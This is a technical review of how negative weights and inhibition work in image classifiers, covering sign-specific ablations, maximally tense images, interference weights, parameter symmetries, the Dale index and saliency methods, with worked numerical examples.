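Sign-specific ablation normally removes the negative weights of one unit and leaves those in the rest of the network, so the theorem doesn't apply to the network as a whole. It does apply to the ablated unit's response to its direct inputs, since raising any of them can no longer lower that response. But one of those inputs may come from a unit that is active when wheels are absent, so the ablated unit could still respond less to a photograph with wheels than to one without.

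### Images that excite and inhibit a unit at once

In the XOR network, the input (1,1) gives the output unit E⁺ = 2 and E⁻ = −2. Hamblin, Saha and colleagues (2024) argue that inhibition should be studied with images that, like this input, strongly excite and strongly inhibit a unit at the same time. They call these maximally tense images.

The reason is the rectifier. Suppose a unit has one behind it, and an experimenter deletes all its negative weights. The output then rises by

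0 if E⁺ + b ≤ 0

min(|E⁻|, E⁺ + b) otherwise

Deleting a unit's negative weights can't raise its output by more than the excitation plus bias, however strong the inhibition is. Suppose a unit with no bias has E⁺ = 0 and E⁻ = −9 on one image, and E⁺ = 5 and E⁻ = −5 on another. Deleting the negative weights leaves the output at 0 on the first image but raises it from 0 to 5 on the second. A search for the most inhibiting image would still return the first, because its pre-activation is lower (−9 versus 0).

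Maximally inhibiting images can therefore mislead. Hamblin and colleagues give a curve detector as one example. Short line segments along a particular curve would presumably excite its detector, but a straight line or a curve with a different bend may contain some of the same segments. The detector needs inhibition to reject these near misses. The image with the lowest possible pre-activation would contain none of the segments and a lot of whatever inhibits the unit, so it might look nothing like the images that could wrongly activate the unit. To study tense images, Hamblin and colleagues split a single image into excitatory and inhibitory components and show them separately.

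In the related conference abstract, Hamblin and colleagues call the inhibition that makes a unit selective its "surround". They report that their virtual lesions support this account, but the abstract gives no effect sizes. Part of the result is also guaranteed when deleting negative weights can only raise the pre-activation, because every image that activated the unit before will still activate it. A lesion experiment is informative when it shows which new images activate the unit. Those images support the idea of a surround if they are near misses, such as straight lines for a curve detector, rather than a random assortment.

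An experiment by Hesse and colleagues helps with this question, although they are more optimistic about minimizing a unit's activation. For each channel in the last layer before the classifier's output, they took the 100 images that activated it most, found the small image patches that activated it least, and pasted these patches into a random corner of the 100 images. Each resulting image contains both what excites the channel and what inhibits it, so it is close to a tense image.

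| Patch inserted | Average activation, VGG19 | Average activation, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.98 | 0.18 |
| Random | 2.68 | 0.16 |
| Least activating | 0.94 | 0.03 |

The random patches show that covering a corner of the image explains little of the drop. For the two convolutional networks, this is good evidence that minimization can find patterns that suppress real excitation. The effect was much weaker in a vision transformer, a network with a different design, where the average was −0.14 without a patch, −0.18 with a random patch and −0.24 with a least activating one. It is probably best to use minimization to find candidate patterns and then test them on images that strongly activate the unit.

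Hesse and colleagues also looked at the inhibiting patches and found that, in ResNet-50, channels that matter for one dog breed were often inhibited by features of a similar breed. A channel important for Border Collies responded least to patches showing Leonbergers. This fits the idea of rejecting near misses, though they noticed the pattern across examples and didn't count how often it occurred.

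### Inhibition that only cancels interference

An inhibiting pattern doesn't have to be related to what the unit detects. Networks can represent more features than they have units through superposition, in which each feature is a pattern of activity across several units. The patterns overlap, so one feature partly activates the patterns of others, and negative weights can cancel this interference. Hamblin and colleagues warn that this produces the same combination of excitation and inhibition as a near miss. They illustrate the problem with small models that compute absolute values and XOR.

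*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), an article in the Transformer Circuits Thread, works through the mechanism in a network that should output the absolute values of its input features. Take two unrelated features p and q that share a hidden unit:

h = max(0, 2p − ½q)

The output for p receives ½h, and the output for q receives 2h. If q = −1 and p = 0, then h = ½. The output for q is correctly 1, and the output for p is ¼ instead of 0, a small error. If p = 1 and q = 0, then h = 2. The output for p is correctly 1, but the output for q is 4 instead of 0. To prevent this, another hidden unit that responds to positive p strongly inhibits the output for q. If it contributes −5, the pre-activation is −1, which the rectifier turns into 0.

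When an experimenter deletes the negative weights of the output unit for q, the unit's response to p = 1 rises from 0 to 4, four times its response of 1 to q = −1. With E⁺ = 4 and E⁻ = −5, the input p = 1 looks like a perfect tense image. But p and q are unrelated, and the inhibition exists only because they share a hidden unit, so it would be wrong to conclude that the output unit has learned to detect "q but not p". The size of E⁻ is also weak evidence of what the unit does. The output rectifier sets any negative total to 0, so overshooting adds almost no error, and E⁻ could as well have been −8.

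Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025), in *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, found similar cancellation in networks trained on logical formulas. One network, with 16 inputs and 16 hidden units, had to detect whether both inputs in any of eight pairs were on. Inputs 3 and 11 formed a pair, and both had positive weights to the same six hidden units. Input 4 belonged to a different pair but shared two of those units with input 3. When inputs 3 and 4 were on together, the two shared units sent a false positive signal to the output, but another hidden unit was also active, and its negative output weight offset this signal. When inputs 3 and 11 were on together, they had opposite effects on that other unit, so it inhibited the output much less.

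This kind of cancellation can be essential to the task. In a larger experiment, Adler and colleagues tracked the weights during training. The patterns among hidden units with positive output weights settled early, while the error was still high. The error disappeared only once the patterns among units with negative output weights had also settled. The share of hidden units with negative output weights depended on the training data, falling from about half with equal numbers of positive and negative examples to very few with 90% positive examples. So a unit's negative weights may partly reflect how often the training set contained cases it had to reject.

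The two kinds of inhibition are hard to tell apart. Deleting a negative weight would make the network's predictions worse in both cases, because cancelling interference is useful too. What the weight inhibits is sometimes a better clue. In the small language model that Turner, Wu and Batson examined in the Transformer Circuits Thread, a feature for Chinese text has its strongest negative weights to word fragments in the Latin alphabet, such as "European", which makes sense as a way to rule out continuations in the wrong script. In the same model, a feature for word endings in European languages, especially French, has its largest weights to fragments in Arabic script. Those weights make no sense and mostly have no useful effect.

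Retraining may offer a more objective test. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) trained a small model twice, with 100 features represented in 20 dimensions. The weights that the task required were clearly positive in both runs, whereas the interference weights were unrelated between runs. They describe the note as preliminary, and in a more realistic version the two kinds of weights overlapped in size, so a large weight could still come from interference. But the same idea could work for sign-specific ablation, at least in a classifier's output units, which are easy to match across runs because the class labels stay the same. Suppose a dog unit starts to respond to wolves when its negative weights are removed. If this happens in every run, the inhibition probably has something to do with dogs. If the unit responds to teapots in the next run instead, the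 inhibition was more likely cancelling interference.

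## When the sign of a weight is not the sign of its effect

A negative weight can raise a unit's response when the input it multiplies is negative. This can happen in tanh networks and in many language models, where a unit typically takes its input from a running total of earlier layers' outputs, whose entries can have either sign.

Suppose the fourth input in the six-input worked example drops to −1. Its weight of −0.6 then contributes +0.6, and deleting it lowers the pre-activation. Deleting all the negative weights of such a unit removes both inhibition and excitation, in proportions that vary with the stimulus. Sorting the inputs by the sign of their contribution separates the two for a single stimulus, but an input can switch groups on the next stimulus, or when the experimenter changes which input level counts as zero.

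A second problem, harder to avoid, is that in some networks an experimenter can reverse the signs of many weights without changing what the network computes.

### Flipping and rescaling a unit

A parameter-space symmetry is a change to a network's weights that leaves its output the same for every input. According to *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks* (2026), a quantity that changes under such a symmetry is a property of a particular set of weights rather than of the function the network has learned. The sign of a weight is sometimes such a quantity.

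The sign reversal of a tanh unit from the previous section is such a symmetry. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) derives it for a unit with incoming weights w, bias b and outgoing weight a:

−a · tanh(−w·x − b) = a · tanh(w·x + b)

The flip also swaps the unit's own positive and negative sets. Comparing the six-input unit with its flipped version on stimulus A shows how this affects an ablation. In this comparison, the unit before the flip has tanh in place of its rectifier and an outgoing weight of 1.

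| Signal passed on for stimulus A | Original | Flipped twin |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Positive weights deleted | −0.20 | 0.83 |
| Negative weights deleted | 0.83 | −0.20 |

Deleting the negative weights slightly strengthens the signal in one network and reverses it in the other, even though the intact networks produce the same output for every input. Each unit can flip independently, so a layer of n tanh units has 2ⁿ equivalent versions. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025), a survey, credits this symmetry to work from 1993.

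Singer, Teramoto and colleagues (2018), in *Sensory cortex is optimized for prediction of future input*, had to deal with it in practice. They trained a network to predict the next 15 milliseconds of a sound from the previous 200, then compared its hidden units with neurons in the auditory cortex of ferrets. Their units used the logistic function h(u) = 1/(1 + exp(−u)), for which h(u) = 1 − h(−u). Flipping a unit therefore also requires a change to the bias of each output it feeds:

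b + a·h(u) = (b + a) − a·h(−u)

(The paper prints the new bias with a minus sign before b, which looks like a misprint.) The ferret neurons typically showed brief excitation followed by longer inhibition. The sign of a model unit was arbitrary, so Singer and colleagues multiplied its weights by −1 where needed to put excitation first. This was a reasonable choice because it matched the neurons' pattern. But ablating the positive weights before this step could have removed the response to recent sound in one unit and to older sound in another.

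Flipping the signs of a rectified unit's incoming and outgoing weights changes the function the network computes. The unit allows only positive rescaling, since max(0, cu) = c · max(0, u) for any c > 0, as *The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof* (2024) points out. For example, multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 leaves the function unchanged. The leaky rectifier also has this rescaling symmetry.

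Rescaling preserves every sign, so the positive and negative sets of a rectified hidden unit are well defined, but it doesn't preserve magnitudes. Suppose someone rescales the unit that supplies the fourth input, so that this input is 10 instead of 1 and its weight is −0.06 instead of −0.6. A gradual ablation that starts with the largest negative weight would now delete −0.3 first, and the output for stimulus B would rise from 0.4 to 0.7 instead of 1.0. The factor of 10 cancels in the contribution wᵢxᵢ, which is a good argument for ranking inputs by contribution in partial ablations. Complete ablations remove the same inputs whichever ranking is used.

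### Adding the same weights to every class

The output layer of a classifier has no rectifier, so it needs separate treatment. Let x be the activity of the last hidden layer, and let zₖ = wₖ·x + bₖ be the logit of class k. If someone adds the same vector v to the weights of every class, every logit changes by the same amount, v·x, and the softmax cancels it:

exp(zₖ + v·x) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ + v·x) = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

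*Noether's Learning Dynamics* (2021) lists this as a translation symmetry of any weights just before a softmax. The vector v has one entry per hidden unit, so we can shift all the outgoing weights of a single hidden unit by any constant.

This matters for the Dale index, which measures how close a unit comes to obeying Dale's law. The index is the larger of the two shares of positive and negative weights among the unit's outputs. It is 0.5 for an even mix and 1 if all the weights have the same sign. Consider a hidden unit with weights to three classes:

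| Constant added | Dog | Cat | Car | Dale index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.3 | 0.67 |
| 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1 |
| −0.6 | −0.1 | −0.5 | −0.9 | 1 |

The unit looks purely excitatory in the second row and purely inhibitory in the third, but the network assigns each photograph the same probabilities in all three rows. The same change can be made to every hidden unit, so any softmax classifier has an equivalent whose output layer obeys Dale's law.

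Ablations of output units depend on the choice of v as well. Deleting the car unit's negative weight raises the car logit in the first row, but in the second row there is no negative weight to delete. Even the preferred image of an intact output unit can change, because the dog logit itself changes by v·x. Only the difference between two logits stays fixed. (A classifier that gives a separate yes-or-no answer for each class has no softmax and doesn't have this problem.)

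### What training does to the class average

In practice, nobody adds an arbitrary vector to the output weights after training, so the question is which of the equivalent versions training produces. The usual loss for an image is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct class. Its gradient for the weights of class k is

∂L/∂wₖ = (pₖ − tₖ) x

where tₖ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The probabilities sum to 1 and so do the targets, so the gradients of all the classes sum to zero. Suppose the hidden unit in the table has an activity of 1 and is the only one active. The probabilities are then 0.47, 0.32 and 0.21. If the photograph shows a dog, one step of gradient descent with a learning rate of 1 moves the weights from 0.5, 0.1 and −0.3 to 1.03, −0.22 and −0.51. Their average is 0.1 before and after.

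Plain gradient descent therefore never changes the class average, meaning the average of a hidden unit's weights over all classes. This average usually starts close to zero, because engineers commonly draw initial weights from a symmetric distribution with a mean of zero, as *Exploring neural oscillations during speech perception via surrogate gradient spiking neural networks* (2024) notes. With 1,000 classes, its typical size is about 3% of that of a single initial weight. Weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at every step, then reduces it further:

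w̄ₜ = (1 − ηλ)ᵗ w̄₀

Here w̄ₜ is the class average after t steps, η is the learning rate and λ is the strength of the decay. With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0001, the average halves about every 69,000 steps. This result still holds with momentum, which only combines past gradients, each of which sums to zero. *Neural Mechanics* (2020) uses symmetries to derive exact equations for how certain combinations of weights change during training, including the effects of weight decay and momentum. A VGG-16 trained on Tiny ImageNet has 12,751 such combinations.

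The popular optimizer Adam is an exception because it divides each weight's gradient by a measure of that gradient's recent size, so the updates don't have to sum to zero. In the example, Adam's first step would move all three weights by the same distance, one up and two down, and the average would fall by a third of that distance. Calculating the class average of a trained network is easy, and safer than assuming that it is small.

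If an input's output weights average close to zero across the classes, a positive weight means that the input favors that class more than it favors the average class, and a negative weight means that it favors it less. Subtracting the average from each weight makes this exact. For example, the weights 0.5, 0.1 and −0.3 become 0.4, 0 and −0.4, so the weight of 0.1 that looked like weak evidence for a cat is neutral.

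Even the centered weights don't determine whether an input raises the probability of a class. That depends on the current probabilities:

∂pₖ/∂x = pₖ (wₖ − Σⱼ pⱼwⱼ)

Suppose the network gives dog a probability of 0.8 and cat and car 0.1 each. The weighted average in the formula is then 0.38. Cat's weight of 0.1 is below that average, so increasing this input makes cat less likely.

### Reading the Dale index

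Centered weights sum to zero across the classes, so they can't all have the same sign unless they are all zero. The centered Dale index can still come close to 1. For example, a hidden unit might add 1 to the logits of 100 classes and nothing to those of the other 900. Its average weight is 0.1, so its centered weights are 0.9 for the 100 classes and −0.1 for the other 900, and its index is 0.9.

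A high Dale index in the output layer can therefore mean that a hidden unit's activity is strong evidence for a few classes and weak evidence against the rest. Any selective feature detector should show roughly this pattern, whether or not the network has anything resembling separate excitatory and inhibitory cells. Ramos-Traslosheros and Ponce found that networks with a higher index in the output layer tend to be more accurate on ImageNet, and this is possibly because their units are more selective. A leftover class average could also raise the index, so it is worth calculating the index both with and without centering.

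The index is safer to interpret in a hidden layer of rectified units, because rescaling multiplies outgoing weights only by positive numbers, which can't change the index, and there is no softmax to cancel a shift. In a tanh network, however, flipping a receiving unit reverses just one of the sender's outgoing weights. A sender with two positive weights and one negative one can then have three positive ones, which raises the index from 0.67 to 1 without changing what the network computes.

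### Paths through several layers

Suppose an experimenter wants to sort the units of an early layer into those that support the dog score and those that oppose it. Each unit's influence travels along many paths, and in a network of rectified units its local effect is

∂y/∂aⱼ = Σ over active paths of (product of the weights along the path)

A path from a unit to the score is active if all the units along it are active. The product of the weights along a path is positive if an even number of them are negative, so a unit that inhibits an inhibiting unit raises the score through that path. The unit's overall effect is the sum of these products over all active paths, so the sign of that effect depends on every later weight and on which units are currently active.

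A small example shows how much this can matter. Let an early unit with activity a feed two later units, which feed the score y:

h₁ = max(0, 1 − a)

h₂ = max(0, a − 2)

y = −2h₁ − h₂

As a rises from 0 to 1, y rises from −2 to 0, because the early unit is switching off h₁, which inhibits the score. Between 1 and 2, both later units are silent and the early unit has no effect. Above 2, it lowers the score by activating h₂. The weights stay the same throughout, but the early unit can raise the score, lower it or have no effect, depending on its own activity. In a real network, its effect would also depend on all the other inputs to the later units.

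### Sorting by effect on the output

Melander and colleagues avoid this problem with CODEC (contribution decomposition), a method that sorts contributions by their effect on the output, usually the highest logit. In ResNet-50, they approximated the contribution integral with ten steps per photograph and repeated the calculation for selected layers.

Melander and colleagues found that the sizes of a channel's positive and negative contributions are highly correlated in early layers. A channel that strongly raises the score in some parts of the image also strongly lowers it in others. The correlation weakens with depth, and later channels act more consistently in one direction. They suggest that early features such as edges are strongly correlated across an image, and that a channel may have to contribute in both directions to remove this redundancy, much as cells in the retina do.

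Part of the trend probably follows from the architecture. After the last convolutional layer, ResNet-50 averages each channel over the whole image and passes the result to the class unit through a single weight. On any one image, all of a channel's locations therefore affect the score through that weight, so mixed contributions are hardly possible. In early layers, each location reaches the score through many different paths. Running the same analysis on an untrained ResNet-50 would show how much of the decorrelation comes from learning.

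CODEC's second stage uses an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce its input from a compact code, to find groups of channels that tend to contribute together. These groups, or modes, reconstruct the contributions well, with an average R² of 0.85. But Melander and colleagues used only positive contributions to find them, so the modes describe only what raises the top score. The formulas in their supplement also add up a channel's contributions over the image before separating the signs, so a channel that contributes +5 in one place and −4 in another counts as +1.

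Melander and colleagues' results for a vision transformer show why a unit's activity is a poor guide to its contribution. They removed groups of units whose activity was associated with a particular class. In the deeper half of the network, this hurt performance on other classes more than on the target class. They suspect that some of these units represent a class but make the network less likely to predict it. If so, sorting them by activity would get their role backward.

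The softmax problem still partly affects CODEC. Adding v to the output weights of every class changes each unit's contribution to the top logit, and could change its sign, without affecting any prediction. A better target is the difference between two logits, in which v cancels. Melander and colleagues tried this with the two highest logits. The contributions were about as sparse as before, and the autoencoder reconstructed them equally well. It would be useful to know how many units' contributions change sign when the target changes.

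### Writing a network as a difference

A different solution keeps track of both signs all the way through the network. Zimmermann and Loho (2026), in *Hidden Monotonicity*, rewrite a trained network of rectified units as g − h, where neither g nor h contains a negative weight. They start from the identity

max(0, a − b) = max(a, b) − b

For a single unit, a is the total of everything that excites it and b the total of everything that inhibits it. In the six-input unit, with its bias of −0.1 counted as inhibition, this gives:

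| Stimulus | Excitation a | Inhibition b | max(a, b) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.3 | 0.2 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| B | 1.5 | 1.1 | 1.5 | 0.4 |
| C | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |

The unit now passes on max(a, b) and b separately instead of their difference. For stimulus C, the ordinary unit passes on 0, while the split unit passes on 1.0 for both values, which preserves how much inhibition it received.

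The next layer has to combine these pairs correctly. Let W⁺ contain its positive weights and W⁻ the magnitudes of its negative ones, and let a⁺ and a⁻ be the two numbers that arrive from each input:

z⁺ = W⁺a⁺ + W⁻a⁻

z⁻ = W⁻a⁺ + W⁺a⁻

A negative weight swaps the two streams, while a positive weight leaves them as they are. Inhibition of an inhibiting signal therefore goes into the positive stream, which matches its effect. Each unit then passes on max(z⁺, z⁻) and z⁻, and the process repeats up to the output.

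The XOR network from the previous section has this form, with g = max(0, x₁ + x₂) and h = 2·max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1). For the inputs (0,0), (1,0), (0,1) and (1,1), g is 0, 1, 1 and 2, and h is 0, 0, 0 and 2. Their difference, g − h, is 0, 1, 1 and 0, which is XOR, though neither function computes it alone. In deeper networks, dropping h differs from deleting the negative weights, because each negative weight appears in both g and h.

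The split isn't unique, because adding the same constant to both numbers leaves their difference unchanged. Stimulus B could just as well give 11.5 and 11.1 as 1.5 and 1.1. The network's function therefore determines only the difference between the two streams, and a large h is not evidence of strong inhibition. Zimmermann and Loho use this freedom to limit the streams' values, which grow rapidly with depth because the streams contain no subtraction. Without correction, values in the late layers of VGG16, an image classifier, reached about 10¹⁸, with rounding errors of about 10⁹.

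They use the split to produce saliency maps, which mark the parts of an image that matter for a class score. One test is whether the brightest point of the map lies on the object. On 566 photographs, their best method passed this test 93.8% of the time for VGG16, against 88.7% for the best existing method they tried and 45.8% for random maps. For ResNet18 the results were nearly equal, at 97.2% and 97.1%. Another test removes the most highlighted pixels and measures how far the class score falls. On this test, an older method did slightly better for VGG16 and several did clearly better for ResNet18. So the split may help locate the object but do little to identify the pixels the network relies on.

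Zimmermann and Loho also varied how much of the split they used in the backward calculation. In a deep layer of VGG16, the original network's gradients placed the brightest point on the object 90% of the time. Mixing the original and split gradients raised this rate to 96%, while using the split gradients alone lowered it to 40%, which is worse than random. Completely separating the two signs apparently removes information needed for a good map.

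The separation was cleaner in small networks that Zimmermann and Loho trained from the start on handwritten digits, each as a difference of two networks, g and h, than in the split versions of VGG16 and ResNet18. They gave g the image and h its negative. For an image of a 3, g responded to the strokes that were there. For the classes 6, 8 and 9, h responded to the gaps between the arches of the 3, where those digits would have ink. This is close to the division one would hope to find between excitatory and inhibitory weights.

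### Why positive weights alone are not enough

Some well-known saliency methods take a shortcut and trace a class score backward through positive contributions only. At each unit they divide its relevance, R, among its inputs:

Rⱼ = Σᵢ [ max(0, wᵢⱼxⱼ) / Σₖ max(0, wᵢₖxₖ) ] Rᵢ

Here i runs over the units that receive input j. In the photograph of a dog on a lawn, the dog unit's contributions were +6 from fur, +1 from the floppy ear and −2 from grass. The rule would assign 6/7 of the unit's relevance to the fur, 1/7 to the ear and none to the grass. For one layer, this is a sensible account of what excites the unit.

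Over many layers it fails, as Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020), in *When Explanations Lie*, showed. Each backward step multiplies the relevance by a matrix with no negative entries. They proved that, under mild conditions, a long product of such matrices approaches a matrix of rank one, which has the form C = cγᵀ. For any starting vector v,

Cv = c(γᵀv)

The term in brackets is a single number. The class being explained affects the map only through v, so it can change the map's strength but not its shape. Programs usually rescale maps before showing them.

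Suppose each step passes 70% of a feature's relevance to the matching feature one layer down and 30% to the other. One class starts with all its relevance on the first feature, and another class with all of it on the second. After one step they have 70:30 and 30:70, and after five they have about 50.5:49.5 and 49.5:50.5. Each step can only average non-negative numbers, so the two patterns keep getting closer. A matrix with negative entries can rotate two patterns without bringing them closer.

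Sixt and colleagues demonstrated the problem on a picture of a cat and a dog, where the map meant to explain VGG-16's score for Persian cat was almost identical to the one for King Charles spaniel. For 200 ImageNet photographs, they also started the backward pass from pairs of random vectors. With nearly all the modified methods, the resulting patterns pointed in almost the same direction (cosine similarity of at least 0.99). Even in a six-layer network, the positive-only rule produced a median similarity above 0.999999.

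DeepLIFT, a method that carries both positive and negative relevance backward, was an exception. Negative relevance becomes positive when it passes through a negative weight, so the two kinds can influence each other. When Sixt and colleagues removed only this mixing, DeepLIFT failed like the others, which is strong evidence that the mixing prevents the failure.

The split network has a similar problem. One of Zimmermann and Loho's methods applies a backward rule of this type to g and h, which have no negative weights. When they randomized the last three layers of VGG16, the ranking of pixels by relevance hardly changed, with a rank correlation of about 1.00. They attribute this to the rapid growth of values in the split network, but the theorem about non-negative matrices could also explain it. Their methods that restore some cancellation were more sensitive to the randomization.

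*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (Zheng, Sang and Xu, 2025) notes that some methods that discard negative relevance are insensitive to randomized weights even though they don't multiply non-negative matrices. It offers a different explanation, that these methods largely reconstruct the input. A rectified unit is active when its weights point broadly in the same direction as the image. If a layer has many units with random weights, the weights of the active ones add up to roughly the image, and randomizing the layer again gives the same result.

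To compare the two explanations, Zheng and colleagues deleted most of the weights in the top layers instead of randomizing them. The maps then lost much of their content. They argue that this contradicts the rank-one account, which in their reading predicts that no change to the top layers should matter. Their conclusion seems too strong. The theorem of Sixt and colleagues excludes some matrices with columns that are zero or at right angles to each other, and deleting most of a layer's weights makes such columns much more likely. Both explanations may be right, with the rank-one result covering the positive-only rule and alignment also covering the other methods.

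Under either explanation, someone extending sign-specific ablation to early layers has to let positive and negative paths cancel before sorting the units by sign, because following only the positive weights back from the dog score would pick out much the same units as following them back from the cat score.

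## What the ablations change in image classifiers

Ramos-Traslosheros and Ponce ran most of their ablations on class units in AlexNet and in VGG and ResNet networks. Removing positive weights destroyed the object in a unit's preferred image, while removing negative weights left the object in place and mostly changed its surroundings.

### Making and measuring the images

The search adjusts a code, a list of numbers that an image generator turns into a picture, rather than the pixels themselves. The CMA-ES algorithm draws a batch of random codes around a starting point, scores each by the unit's response to the resulting picture, and draws the next batch around the codes that scored best.

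Xiao and Kreiman (2020), in *XDream*, tested a similar search that uses a genetic algorithm. AlexNet's goldfish unit gave a response of 40.55 to the best of more than 1.4 million ImageNet photographs, and the search found an image that produced 72.42 after trying 10,000 pictures. In *High-performance Evolutionary Algorithms for Online Neuron Control* (2022), CMA-ES reached maximum responses 66% higher than a genetic algorithm did in artificial networks, mainly because it searches locally and takes smaller steps as it goes. In an ablation experiment, a weak search could miss an object that the ablated unit still prefers.

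Ramos-Traslosheros and Ponce used two generators, DeePSiM and BigGAN. In *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds across the visual hierarchy* (2026), Wang and Ponce say that DeePSiM produces textures without coherent objects and that BigGAN produces photorealistic, object-like pictures.

Ramos-Traslosheros and Ponce measured change by the cosine similarity between the activity patterns that the images produced in other trained classifiers. They also used LPIPS, a measure of visual difference based on a network's internal features. They used the object detector YOLOv7 to give each image an objectness score, which estimates how likely the image is to contain an object of any kind. They also compared the images' spatial frequencies, which range from low for coarse layout to high for fine detail.

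| Measure | Positive weights removed | Negative weights removed |
|---|---|---|
| Highest response the search finds | Much lower | Slightly higher |
| Similarity to the intact unit's images | Falls sharply | Changes very little |
| Objectness | Falls clearly | Nearly unchanged |
| Spatial frequencies most affected | Low | High |
| Visible result | Object unrecognizable | Same object, different background or colors |

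The pattern held across the 100 classes they tested, and LPIPS gave the same result as cosine similarity.

### What the arithmetic leaves open

The first row of the table follows from the bounds on ablated responses, so it would look the same for a unit with random weights. Much of the second row is also unsurprising, because the search avoids features that inhibit the unit even when the unit is intact, and nothing in the search favors showing the object once the positive weights are removed.

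Partial ablations are more informative than complete ones. When a unit loses half of its positive weight by magnitude, many inputs can still activate it, and no mathematical bound implies that its preferred image should stop looking like a dog. The ablation strength at which the dog disappears is therefore an empirical finding about how the unit's preference depends on its largest weights.

The paper's main claim is about which kind of image content goes with which sign, and this also does not follow from the arithmetic. The table contains less evidence for the claim than its number of rows suggests, because two of the results, the loss of the object and the loss of low frequencies, probably reflect the same effect. An object that fills much of a picture is a large, coarse shape, so a picture that loses its object will usually lose low frequencies as well.

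The background may also change for a less interesting reason. The invented dog unit has negative weights for wheels and grass. Once those weights are removed, wheels and grass no longer lower the unit's activation, so the search can put them anywhere they don't displace the dog. That leaves the background, even though a wheel is part of an object. A unit with negative weights only for cats and cars could therefore also show a new background after the ablation.

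Comparing the 20 images made for each condition could help tell the explanations apart. If the background has merely become irrelevant, it should vary between searches, except for whatever the generator tends to produce by default. If it changes in the same way each time, the remaining positive weights must favor something there. Looking at what the negatively weighted inputs respond to is a more direct test.

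### Channels that mostly excite or mostly inhibit

Ramos-Traslosheros and Ponce did something similar in the intermediate layers. They picked the channels whose outgoing weights were most consistently positive or most consistently negative, and examined the features those channels represent. The mostly positive channels responded to compact, object-like features, and the mostly negative ones to features spread across the background. In AlexNet's last convolutional layer, these features included snouts and eyes for the positive channels, and sky and grass for the negative ones.

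This is better evidence that negative weights carry background content, because the images show what the negative channels detect rather than what a later unit does without them. But it doesn't establish how those channels affect class scores. A sky channel that inhibits a unit in the next layer may support the class "airliner" if that unit inhibits the airliner score.

Classifying a channel by the sign of most of its outgoing weights can also be misleading at the output layer. A snout detector in the last hidden layer might have positive weights to ImageNet's roughly 120 dog breeds and negative weights to the other 880 or so classes. It would count as mostly negative, although it gives positive input to every dog unit.

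The link between weight sign and spatial frequency differs between layers. In AlexNet's first layer, the positive channels detected fine edges without color and the negative ones detected coarse blobs of color, so positive weights went with high frequencies. At the output layer, positive weights go with low frequencies. This latter pattern therefore describes class units and their preferred images, and it probably arises because the objects are large.

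*Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images* (2024) gives some reason to doubt that each late-layer unit simply pairs an object with an obvious opposite background. In this study, people learned to predict which images would most inhibit a first-layer unit after seeing the images that most excited it. They could not learn to do this for later layers, where the relation between exciting and inhibiting images seemed arbitrary. If the pairing were simple, the task should have been easier. The result is still compatible with late units rejecting backgrounds, since someone could know that a unit rejects backgrounds without knowing which ones.

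### Robust, self-supervised and tanh networks

The division between positive and negative weights was clearer in networks with adversarial training, which uses images altered slightly to fool the network. In a robust ResNet-50, removing negative weights often turned the background white. A lack of constraint on the background would explain a random mix of textures better than it explains white, unless the generator draws white by default when the background has no effect on the unit.

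Ramos-Traslosheros and Ponce also found that networks able to withstand larger perturbations showed larger drops in image similarity at most ablation strengths. At α = 0.7, the rank correlation was −0.51 for positive ablations (p = 9 × 10⁻⁶) and −0.52 for negative ones (p = 6 × 10⁻⁶).

These two correlations are almost identical, so they show that robust networks are more sensitive to losing weights of either sign, but not that robustness widens the gap between the signs. The p-values imply about 70 data points. If several of those come from the same network, they aren't independent and the p-values are too small. Robust networks also tend to produce more legible preferred images, so a division that exists in every network would be easier to see in robust ones.

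The self-supervised network in the study used SimSiam, a method that trains a network to represent two altered versions of a photograph in the same way, without labels. The division was slightly weaker in this network, and the object disappeared at lower ablation strengths. So a network can learn features that divide in this way without labels. But a self-supervised network has no class units until someone trains an output layer on top of it with labels, and those labels help determine which features get positive weights.

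With tanh in place of the rectifier, removing either sign changed the images by similar amounts, which the earlier argument about bounds explains. Tanh units are also symmetric in sign, so image content can't be tied to sign in such a network. If the initial weights come from a distribution that is symmetric around zero, a tanh unit and its sign-flipped version are equally likely starting points, and training affects both identically. A snout feature is then as likely to reach the dog unit through a negative weight as through a positive one.

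The rectifier breaks this symmetry, so positive and negative weights can encode different content, but it doesn't determine which content each sign encodes. The tanh result is therefore a good check that the method works, but weak evidence for any particular account of what negative weights do in rectified networks.

### How far the preferred images can be trusted

Almost all of these results depend on synthetic images, and each image generator has its own bias. BigGAN tends to produce objects whatever the unit responds to, so the loss of recognizable objects after a positive ablation is strong evidence, but an object that survives a negative ablation is weak evidence. DeePSiM rarely produces a coherent object, so an object that survives is more informative than one that disappears. Agreement between the two generators is stronger evidence than either result alone.

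DeePSiM learned to reconstruct images from the activity of AlexNet's layers, so it might show what AlexNet represents better than what other networks represent. Xiao and Kreiman tested this on networks with different designs and on a network trained to classify scenes. For most layers, the search still found images that activated units more strongly than the best photographs did. A version of the generator trained on scenes instead of objects worked about as well. But these tests measured only activation, and two generators can reach the same activation with quite different pictures, so the results don't show that a generator leaves the balance between object and background unchanged.

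The measurements have a similar weakness. Training makes an ImageNet classifier partly insensitive to backgrounds, because it has to recognize a dog whether the dog is on grass or on a sofa. Measurements of image change that use such classifiers will therefore tend to give a new background less weight than a new object. This alone could make negative ablations look milder than positive ones. One check would be to change only the background or only the object in an image and compare how much similarity is lost.

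The standard version of YOLOv7 has learned to detect 80 kinds of everyday objects. Many ImageNet classes, such as honeycomb, are not among them, so a good preferred image for one of those classes could receive a low score. This shouldn't matter much when comparing positive and negative ablations, because both start from the same intact image, but it makes the size of the drop in score hard to compare between classes.

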